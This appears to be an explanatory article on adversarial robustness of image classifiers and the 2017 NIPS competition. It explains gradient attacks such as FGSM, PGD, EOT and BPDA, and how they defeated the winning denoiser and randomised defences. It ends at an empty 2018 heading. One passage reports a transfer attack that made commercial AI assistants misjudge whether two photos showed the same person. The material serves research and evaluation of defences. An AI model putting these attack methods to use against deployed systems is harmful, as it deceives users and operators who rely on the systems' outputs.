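# Defences that withstand white-box gradient attacks in adversarial robustness competitions

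## Adversarial attacks, defences and what each side knows

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "beagle" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Someone can make these networks return a wrong label by deliberately changing a picture slightly, even when a person would see no difference. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Two research groups demonstrated this weakness independently in 2013, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to label such pictures correctly. Since 2017, public competitions have measured it by running some teams' attacks against other teams' models.

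In ordinary testing, the researcher who invents a defence also chooses the attacks to test it with, and the defence may survive all of those but fail against another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, argue that a contest comes closer to real conditions because independent attackers have a reason to win. The meaning of a defence's score depends on the rules, especially how far the attackers may change a picture and how much they know about the model.

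### Budgets and scores

A colour image is stored as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, running from 0 to 255 (or from 0 to 1 after division by 255). The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much an attacker may change these numbers. An L-infinity budget applies to each number separately. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every number, but none by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length about 3.5. An attacker with an L2 budget of 3.5 could instead turn four pixels from black to white.

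Neither measure describes real attackers well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such budgets highly limited as a picture of real threats. They still defend using them, because others can refute a claim that states a precise budget, and because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Budgets also have a ceiling. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

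Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Averaging robust accuracy over several attacks can overstate a model's robustness. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the test images, the average is 50%, even though every image is misclassified under one of the attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it. Some competitions adopted this all-or-nothing accuracy. Another approach drops the fixed budget and reports the typical size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model.

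An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the particular wrong label that the attacker picked. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label a beagle "toaster" on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the model answers "basset hound", the targeted attack has failed even though the model is wrong. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) therefore point out in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that holding only against targeted attacks is a weaker claim for a defence. Targeted attacks are a sensible choice for researchers demonstrating an attack, because they are harder to carry out. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used them on ImageNet in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman proves little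 about an attack's power. For the same reason, they give a defence an easier test, and Athalye and colleagues add that the defender's harder task is to resist untargeted attacks.

### From one gradient step to many

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network does badly on image x with true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. The same calculation can give the gradient with respect to the pixels. An attacker who has the network keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixels so that the loss goes up.

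Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest way to do this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack moves each input by the full budget, ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The proposed explanation for why one such step can do so much harm is that many small effects add up. Consider a linear score, a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m. Moving every input by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε × m × n. For the 12,288 inputs of a 64 × 64 colour image, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that comes to 0.0314 × 0.01 × 12,288, or about 3.9. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class, a drop of 3.9 takes the model from 90% confidence to about 16%. With random noise of the same size, the effects mostly cancel, and the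 typical shift is about 0.035, roughly a hundred times smaller.

Deep networks are not linear, and a gradient taken at the original image may mislead once the image has moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack, meaning an attack by someone who has the architecture and weights. The update is

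xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection back into the budget. Under an L-infinity budget a run goes like this:

1. The attacker picks a random starting point among the images within ε of the original. Without the random start, PGD is the older "basic iterative method".
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and moves every input by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
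3. Any input that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any that has left the valid pixel range goes back into it. This is the projection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The attacker may then restart from new random points, and the attack counts as a success if any run fools the model.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. The steps add up to 14, enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget and keep moving along it. More restarts and more steps both strengthened the attack on their defended network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network kept 93.2% accuracy under one run of 40 steps, 90.4% under 20 restarts of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 restarts of 100 steps.

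"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports running PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images and finding that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Based on these experiments, the paper conjectures that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. It acknowledges that isolated, much worse perturbations may exist where gradient steps seldom lead.

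### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues built their defence around the same attack. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E is the average over training images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which the training program solves approximately by running PGD on each batch of images against the current weights. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem, in which the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Each adjustment makes the old perturbations out of date, so the program computes new ones for the next batch. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the exact worst case is a valid direction for the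 outer step. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only approximate worst cases, but in practice the adversarial loss fell steadily.

Adversarial training with K PGD steps takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, because each attack step adds a forward and backward pass through the network to the one pair that an ordinary training step needs. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418. Their faster variant uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats every batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. With eight repeats, it took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for seven-step PGD training.

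Training against PGD also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. In the same comparison, the ordinary network classified 95.0% of them correctly and the seven-step PGD network 87.3%. The network also has to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify unmodified images.

### What the attacker knows

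Competition rules have given attackers three main levels of access. At the lowest level, the attacker has no access to the model and can only attempt a transfer attack, building adversarial examples on their own surrogate model in the hope that these also fool the target. At the next level, the attacker can send the model images and see its answers. NIST separates score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence in each class, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. The first decision-based method, the Boundary Attack, takes random steps along the boundary between two classes and keeps those that bring it closer to the original image. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was not abnormal for such searches to take more than 100,000 queries, while NIST now says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

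Full white-box access is the highest level of attacker knowledge. NIST's definition includes knowledge of any defence in place, so it allows for adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming this much knowledge by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. White-box robustness also covers the weaker levels, since an attacker with the weights can always ignore them and run a black-box attack. Robustness at the weaker levels does not guarantee white-box robustness, and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how large the gap can be.

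| Model on which the attacker computes gradients | Attack | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified images) | None | 87.3% |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% |
| Same architecture, separate adversarial training | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| The defended network itself | FGSM | 56.1% |
| The defended network itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| The defended network itself | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

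Every attack in the table uses the same budget. This defence would have appeared nearly perfect in a contest that allowed only transfer attacks from ordinary networks.

Adversarial examples built on one model can also fool another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this transfer to the training data. Images contain faint patterns, which they call non-robust features, that correlate with the correct label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them for one network tends to reverse them for another. In their main experiment, they perturbed training images until a standard network assigned them a different class, relabelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. The whole training set looked mislabelled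 to a person, yet the new network did well on unmodified test images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example arises this way, and they cite a way to construct examples that do not.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the input image, at budgets above 8/255, fooled the other networks about as often as the ones they came from, or slightly less often. Perturbations of a network's internal activations mostly failed to transfer to the others. They argue that networks trained alike compute similar functions from image to label, even though they represent the image differently inside.

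Kurakin and colleagues report that the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost all, depending on the attack. They suggest building examples that fool several surrogates at once. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates produce perturbations that transfer more widely, which fits the gap between 86.0% and 64.2% in the table. In a comparison of deepfake detectors, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended on the pairing of surrogate and target, so a low transfer rate might reflect a poor match instead of a robust target. This is a serious problem for any contest without white-box attacks, because a defence can do well simply by being unlike the attackers' surrogates.

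Transfer attacks can still do harm. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes an attack that perturbed images using only public CLIP models, which match pictures with text, and fooled commercial systems without access to their weights. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking both asserted that an original photograph and its altered version showed different people.

### Gradient masking

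A defence can also defeat white-box attacks without being robust. In gradient masking, the gradients are missing or point the wrong way, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist within the budget. An easy way to cause this is to multiply a network's logits, its raw class scores, by a very large constant. The network gives every image the same label as before, so the same perturbations would fool it, but its confidence is so close to 100% that the computed gradient can round to zero.

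*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that masking can arise by accident when adversarial training uses a one-step attack. Training can reduce the loss on one-step examples either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface sharply around each image, so that a single gradient no longer points towards a damaging perturbation. The second happened with Inception v3, an ImageNet network. A white-box one-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%, while examples transferred from a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. An attacker with the weights could also have used the transferred examples, so the lower white-box figure showed that the one-step attack was missing damaging perturbations, not that the network was robust to them. The paper's remedy was to train partly on examples from other, fixed networks, because the network in training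 cannot influence the strength of those examples.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) revived one-step training by combining FGSM with a random start. After six minutes of training, its CIFAR-10 network reached 45% robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. One-step training remained prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network abruptly loses its resistance to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack.

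Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking that should not occur if the attack is working: a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one; a black-box attack beats a white-box one; an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images; random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed; and a larger budget brings no more successes. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, using attacks adapted to non-differentiable or random components. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues showed no masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

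The signs are much more useful for catching a bad evaluation than for approving a good one. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers nevertheless began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) then described a defence that passed all five checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masking.

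### Upper and lower bounds

A model's true robust accuracy for a given perturbation budget is the share of test images for which no permitted perturbation causes an error. A successful attack shows that such a perturbation exists for an image, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because it has tried only a few of the possibilities. With 12,288 inputs, each free to move by up to 8 brightness steps either way, the number of possible perturbations has more than 15,000 digits. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and Engstrom and colleagues describe weak attacks as giving loose bounds and stronger attacks tighter ones. In the white-box rows of the table, 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% are all valid upper bounds for the same network, so its true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

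A lower bound needs a proof. Researchers now usually divide defences into empirical ones, which they judge by attacks, and certified ones, which come with a guarantee for individual inputs; *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses this division. One certified method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of outputs that a whole range of inputs could produce. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no perturbation below a certain L2 length can overturn it, except for a small, known probability that the sampling has misled. Together the two kinds of evidence bracket the truth:

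certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Measured robustness can be much higher than certified robustness. Shafahi and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 12% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 3, which they treat as roughly equivalent to an L-infinity budget of 2/255. At that L-infinity budget, *Fast is better than free* reports 43% accuracy under PGD. The comparison puts the certificate at a disadvantage, since the networks differ and an L2 ball of that size contains many perturbations that the L-infinity budget forbids. The same mismatch of norms affects *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), where measured robustness at small budgets is also well above the certified level. Certificates are conservative by design, and the gap probably reflects both proofs and attacks that are too weak. Carlini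 and colleagues also note that a certificate covers only the specific images that have been checked, so it gives no guarantee for new ones.

A competition that ranks defences by the attacks they survive gives an upper bound on each defence's robustness. How close that bound is to the true robustness depends on who entered and what the rules let them see.

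## 2017: the first NIPS competition and the failure of its winning denoiser

The research group Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The contest ran on Kaggle, a data science competition website, from July to 1 October 2017. The organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, received 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences for the final round. Every entry was a program, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence.

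The final test used 5,000 secret images in ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The organisers collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. The set was easier than ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues, who supplied a baseline defence, report that their network correctly classified 97.9% of the unmodified images. Almost all errors in the contest therefore came from the attacks.

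The organisers split the images into batches of 100 and drew an L-infinity budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. An attack program received the images and the budget, and had 500 seconds to return altered versions. The organisers' software then clipped any change that exceeded the budget. Attack programs could not query the defences, so attackers had to build examples on surrogate models and rely on them transferring.

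The time limit also kept attacks short. The winning untargeted attack took ten gradient steps and still needed about 420 seconds per batch. A few months later, Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps in their white-box tests. They argue that artificial limits on an attacker's computation make little sense, because a defence that merely takes longer to attack is no more robust.

### Average and worst-case scores

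A defence d earned one point for each altered image that it classified correctly. With A as the set of attacks, N as the number of images, Iₖ as image k and yₖ as its true label, the official score was

average(d) = (1 / |A|N) · Σ over a in A · Σ over k of [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

where the square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. After the contest the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against its most damaging attack:

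worst(d) = min over a in A of (1/N) · Σ over k of [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

The worst-case score is still more lenient than all-or-nothing accuracy, because it takes one attack at a time. An image that survives the most damaging attack counts as correct even if another attack fools the defence on it. (Under all-or-nothing scoring, the 2017 winner later managed 0.04%.)

| Rank | Entry | Average | Worst case | Median seconds per 100 images |
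|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
| 56 | Baseline (ensemble adversarial training) | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

The two scores rank the defences very differently because a single attack hardly changes the average. Attacks that crashed or ran out of time were excluded. The published point totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks counted, so each made up about 0.7% of the average. The most damaging attack on TSAIL's defence caused errors on 88.2% of the images, but it lowered the defence's average accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points from the 95.9% achieved against the other 144 attacks.

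Many of the attacks were also weak. The organisers' baseline attack, a single FGSM step, fooled the defences on 34.6% of images on average and still ranked 44th, ahead of about half of the untargeted entries. The best untargeted attack fooled them on 78.2%. Targeted attacks seldom transferred, and even the best produced its chosen label only 40.2% of the time. A defence could get a high average score by withstanding the many weak attacks, even if one or two strong ones defeated it.

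The baseline's results depended heavily on what attackers could see. It came first of 70 entries in the first practice round, with 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, so anyone could compute gradients through it. TSAIL's team, which also won both attack tracks, built its untargeted attack on eight public networks including this one. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both tracks, included it among the seven networks used to build an untargeted attack. In Huang's own tests at 16/255, the attack fooled the published network on 87.4% of images, but fooled two similar networks left out of the attack on only 62.8% and 58.1%. By the final round the baseline's average had fallen to 77.3% and its worst case was 1.9%. The contest had in effect included a white-box test of one defence, though publication may not account for the whole drop in the average, because attacks had improved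 in general by then.

Most of the top teams used the published network inside their own defences. Rafael Moraes's entry randomly perturbed each image before passing it to that network, which raised the worst-case accuracy from 1.9% to 53.6%, the highest in the contest. Attackers who had computed gradients through the network alone had not allowed for the extra step. The entry's true robustness is at most 53.6%, and probably well below that, since no attacker had access to the combined defence.

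### The winning denoiser

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, tried to remove the perturbation before the image reached the classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, describe the method. Its main part is a U-net, a neural network whose first half reduces the image to coarser and coarser maps of features and whose second half enlarges them again. Direct links carry fine detail from each level of the first half to the matching level of the second. The U-net, D, takes an adversarial image x′ and predicts the perturbation. Subtracting the prediction gives the cleaned image:

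x̂ = x′ − D(x′)

Predicting the perturbation is easier than reconstructing the whole image. An ordinary denoising autoencoder, which compresses the image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it, reduced accuracy on unmodified images from 76.7% to 58.3%, while the U-net reduced it only to 75.3%.

Liao and colleagues first trained the U-net to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel, with the loss ‖x̂ − x‖₁ (the sum of the absolute differences). At ε = 16/255, this reduced the average pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale. Yet the classifier, Inception v3, labelled only 13.8% of the cleaned images correctly, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. The team measured the remaining perturbation at each layer and found that it grew as it passed through the classifier. By the top layer, it was almost as large as it was without the denoiser.

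Their solution was to measure the error inside the classifier instead of in the pixels. With f_l(x) standing for the output of the classifier's layer l, the new loss is

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Each training step passes the original and the cleaned image through the classifier, compares the outputs at layer l and adjusts the U-net to reduce the difference. The classifier's own weights stay fixed. Liao and colleagues tried this with the logits and with the last convolutional layer, whose features the network uses to choose a class. Neither version needs the true labels.

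| Protection for Inception v3 | Unmodified images | Attacks built on bare Inception v3 | Attacks built on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| U-net, feature loss | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| U-net, logit loss | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

All the attacks in this table had a budget of 16/255. The team made 210,000 adversarial training images from 30,000 photographs, using FGSM and iterative attacks of two, four and eight steps on three public networks, singly and in combination. Training took fewer than 30 passes through these images, whereas ensemble adversarial training had needed about 200 passes through 1.2 million images. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 also protected a ResNet, a different type of network, almost as well as a denoiser made for it. Another,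 trained on only 750 of the 1,000 classes, kept 65.7% accuracy on the other 250 under the attacks built on Inception v3.

The guided denoiser removed part of the adversarial perturbation and added a new one that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer, so Liao and colleagues call it an "anti-adversarial transformer". Despite the denoiser's name, its outputs differed more from the original photographs in pixel values than the adversarial images did. The classifier's answer now depended on small patterns produced by a second neural network, which had no protection of its own.

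For the contest, the team used the feature loss and 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16/255. They trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers, two of which had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The entry averaged the four sets of logits and returned the class with the highest average. It was the fastest of the top five entries.

### Ensemble adversarial training and random resizing

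Tramèr and colleagues designed the baseline's training method to avoid the masking that one-step adversarial training can cause. For each batch, the training program replaces half of the images with adversarial versions, made by a single step towards the class that the source network considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL))

The program picks the source network at random from the network being trained and a few fixed, pretrained networks. For the baseline, an Inception-ResNet v2, the fixed networks were an ordinary Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2.

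Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with 20 transfer attacks from networks that were not used in training. At ε = 16/256, the most damaging attack caused an error rate of 44.4% on an undefended Inception-ResNet v2, 34.5% after ordinary one-step adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble adversarial training. On unmodified images, the ensemble-trained network's error rate was 20.2%, against 19.6% for the undefended network. The paper also proves a bound on the error under future black-box attacks, provided that these are not much stronger on average than the training attacks. Iterative attacks that use the network's own gradients do not meet that condition, and Tramèr and colleagues state that the method does not resist them.

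The second-placed team, iyswim, put two random operations in front of this network. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the defence, which enlarges each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the border with zeros. An image of side r can go in (332 − r)² positions, so sizes from 299 to 330 give 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defence needs no training, and on images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 97.3%.

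The idea for random resizing and padding came from a weakness of iterative attacks, whose perturbations often fit one network so closely that they fail on another. Xie and colleagues expected that slightly resizing or shifting an image would also make the perturbations fail. They first attacked an undefended Inception v3 with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two iterative methods that look for small perturbations. Both reduced its accuracy to 0%, but with random resizing and padding the network correctly classified 98.3% of the same DeepFool images and 96.9% of the Carlini–Wagner images. DeepFool in particular stops almost as soon as an image crosses into another class, so moving the image by a pixel or two can return it to its original class.

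Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about the randomisation. In their strongest test, the attacker looked for one perturbation that worked for all of 21 fixed patterns (five sizes, with up to five positions each). The randomised Inception v3 then kept 62.9% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 32.8% under FGSM at ε = 10/255. The adversarially trained network kept 86.1% and 87.9%. The team did not try to attack all 12,528 patterns, calling this "computationally impossible" and adding that such an attack might never converge.

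The contest entry used sizes from 310 to 330, flipped each image left to right with probability one half and averaged the predictions for 30 random patterns. It raised the published network's average from 77.3% to 92.4%. The fourth-placed entry, by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, also altered the image first. It replaced each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 window, then passed the result to several adversarially trained networks. Berdibekov generated his test attacks without the filter and acknowledged that this was "not exactly a white-box attack". TSAIL had tested its denoiser in the same way.

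### Gradients through the whole defence

Liao and colleagues did report white-box results. They computed those attacks on Inception v3 alone, and the denoiser then processed the finished images. The attack therefore followed the gradient of L(f(x), y), where f is the classifier, although the model it was supposed to fool was f(x − D(x)). An attacker who has the whole defence would use

∇ₓ L( f(x − D(x)), y )

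This takes no special technique, because the U-net is differentiable and standard software can carry the gradient back through the classifier and the U-net to the pixels. Training the denoiser already required most of that calculation, since the guided loss sends gradients back through the classifier to adjust the U-net's weights.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the defence for *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* and tested it at ε = 2/255. It kept 75% accuracy against examples made on the undefended classifier, but 0% against PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini reported in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that unmodified PGD also reduced the accuracy of TSAIL's released code and trained models to 0%, at ε = 4/255, the smallest budget in the contest.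 A targeted version produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

Neither paper gives a separate figure for the four-classifier contest entry. The entry averages the classifiers' logits, which is a differentiable operation, so the same attack applies. Its two adversarially trained classifiers might have made the attack somewhat harder, but they were not robust to iterative white-box attacks either.

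Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true error under attack and the error measured with that attack. For the denoiser under transfer attacks, the gap was 75 percentage points. Running a transfer attack for longer may not close such a gap, because the attack is optimised against a different model. The denoiser's failure was simpler than gradient masking, since its gradients were usable and the original test had left half of the defence out of the attack.

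### Averaging over random transformations

Random resizing and padding take slightly more work, because the gradient changes with every draw. An attacker who follows the gradient for one pattern gets a perturbation that suits that pattern and may fail on the next. *Expectation over transformation* (EOT), a technique that Athalye and other co-authors had published in 2017, aims at the average over all patterns. With t as a random transformation, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, and a few samples are enough to estimate it:

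∇ₓ E_t[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E_t[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ from i = 1 to k of ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Each step of the attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker draws k new random transformations of the current image.
2. For each one, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss through the classifier and back through the transformation to the original pixels.
3. The attacker averages the k gradients, takes a small step in the resulting direction and projects the image back into the budget.

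Effects that depend on a particular pattern tend to cancel in the average, while changes that do harm under most patterns add up. Each step draws new patterns, so the perturbation cannot overfit to a fixed set, as Athalye and colleagues think it did in the 21-pattern test. The attacker can estimate the average from a sample, without going through all 12,528 patterns. The defence only works if the classifier gives the right answer under almost any pattern, and a classifier that treats them so similarly is likely to have some of the same weaknesses under different patterns.

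With this attack, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the randomised Inception v3 from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). They counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and by that standard they also got their chosen target label for every image. Uesato and colleagues, who drew a new pattern at each step, reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1% at ε = 2/255. The results show that resizing and padding add little against an informed attacker. Both groups tested the randomisation without the adversarially trained network that iyswim had used in the contest, so the results do not give the full entry's white-box accuracy. The entry's averaging over 30 patterns would not have helped much, because it brings the prediction closer to the expectation that the attack targets.

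Huang's untargeted attack had already used a version of the technique in the contest, averaging gradients over random rotations, stretches and other distortions of the image. It had the highest worst-case score of any attack, fooling even the most resistant defence on 34.1% of images. However, Huang had to apply it to surrogate networks, and the runner-up defence still averaged 92.4% over all the attacks. When Athalye and colleagues applied the same principle directly to that defence, they reduced its accuracy to zero.

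Randomised defences have continued to fail in this way. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) examines "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that applies random transformations to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Both the randomness and the combination of predictions masked gradients. At ε = 8/255, standard adaptive attacks reduced the defence's accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

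### Steps without a usable gradient

Some defences include a step with no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, and a tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded numbers unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues handle such steps with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards.

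If g is a cleaning step that changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is to pretend that g does nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), with the right-hand side evaluated at the point g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but it still finds adversarial examples. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced the real step with the stand-in in the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely, because it was then attacking a different model.

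They used BPDA against JPEG compression and against reducing the number of brightness levels. They combined BPDA with EOT against defences that were both random and non-differentiable, such as rebuilding an image from patches of clean photographs. The strongest of the five image transformations they tested fell to 0% accuracy. Athalye and Carlini later used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 0% at ε = 4/255 on Pixel Deflection, a defence that replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the image. Attacking resizing and padding did not require BPDA, because both are differentiable.

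Uesato and colleagues' attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), does not compute gradients. It shifts every pixel value up or down at random by a small amount δ, applies the opposite shift to the original image, and compares the model's scores for the two results. The difference gives an estimate of the slope in that direction, and the attack averages estimates over many directions to choose its next step. Because the shifts have a finite size, they can also reveal a slope that an exact gradient misses on a flat or jagged surface. SPSA reduced accuracy under JPEG compression from 15% to 0% at ε = 2/255, though it is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks on differentiable models.

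Uesato and colleagues also used SPSA to check the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. If that method had worked by masking gradients, an attack that does not rely on them should have beaten PGD. At ε = 8/255, the network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and PGD failed and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", but the two attacks did not agree in this way on the image-cleaning and randomised defences that they tested.

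### Attackers who do not know about the defence

Liao and colleagues had qualified their white-box claim in a footnote, which says that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks", Carlini and Wagner's term for attacks by someone unaware that a defence is in place. On that reading, the 0% result does not contradict their measurements. They also argued that protection against black-box attacks is more desirable because real attackers seldom have a system's weights. However, their abstract describes the protected classifier as more robust to "either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks", and a reader who missed the footnote would take this to include an attacker with access to the whole defence.

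Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attackers "is not useful". Carlini and Wagner had defined this extremely weak attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it, and many earlier defences had already passed that test. A serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present and try to get round it. Even in the usual black-box setting, the attacker knows that the defence exists and lacks only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones.

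The contest's results give both sides some support. TSAIL's defence averaged 95.3% against programs from independent teams, so it did protect against typical transfer attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues took the results as a sign that practical systems might reach a reasonable level of black-box robustness. But the attack that cut its accuracy to 11.8% also came from a team that could not see or query the defence.

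## 2018: logit pairing, its claims and the longer attacks that undid most of them

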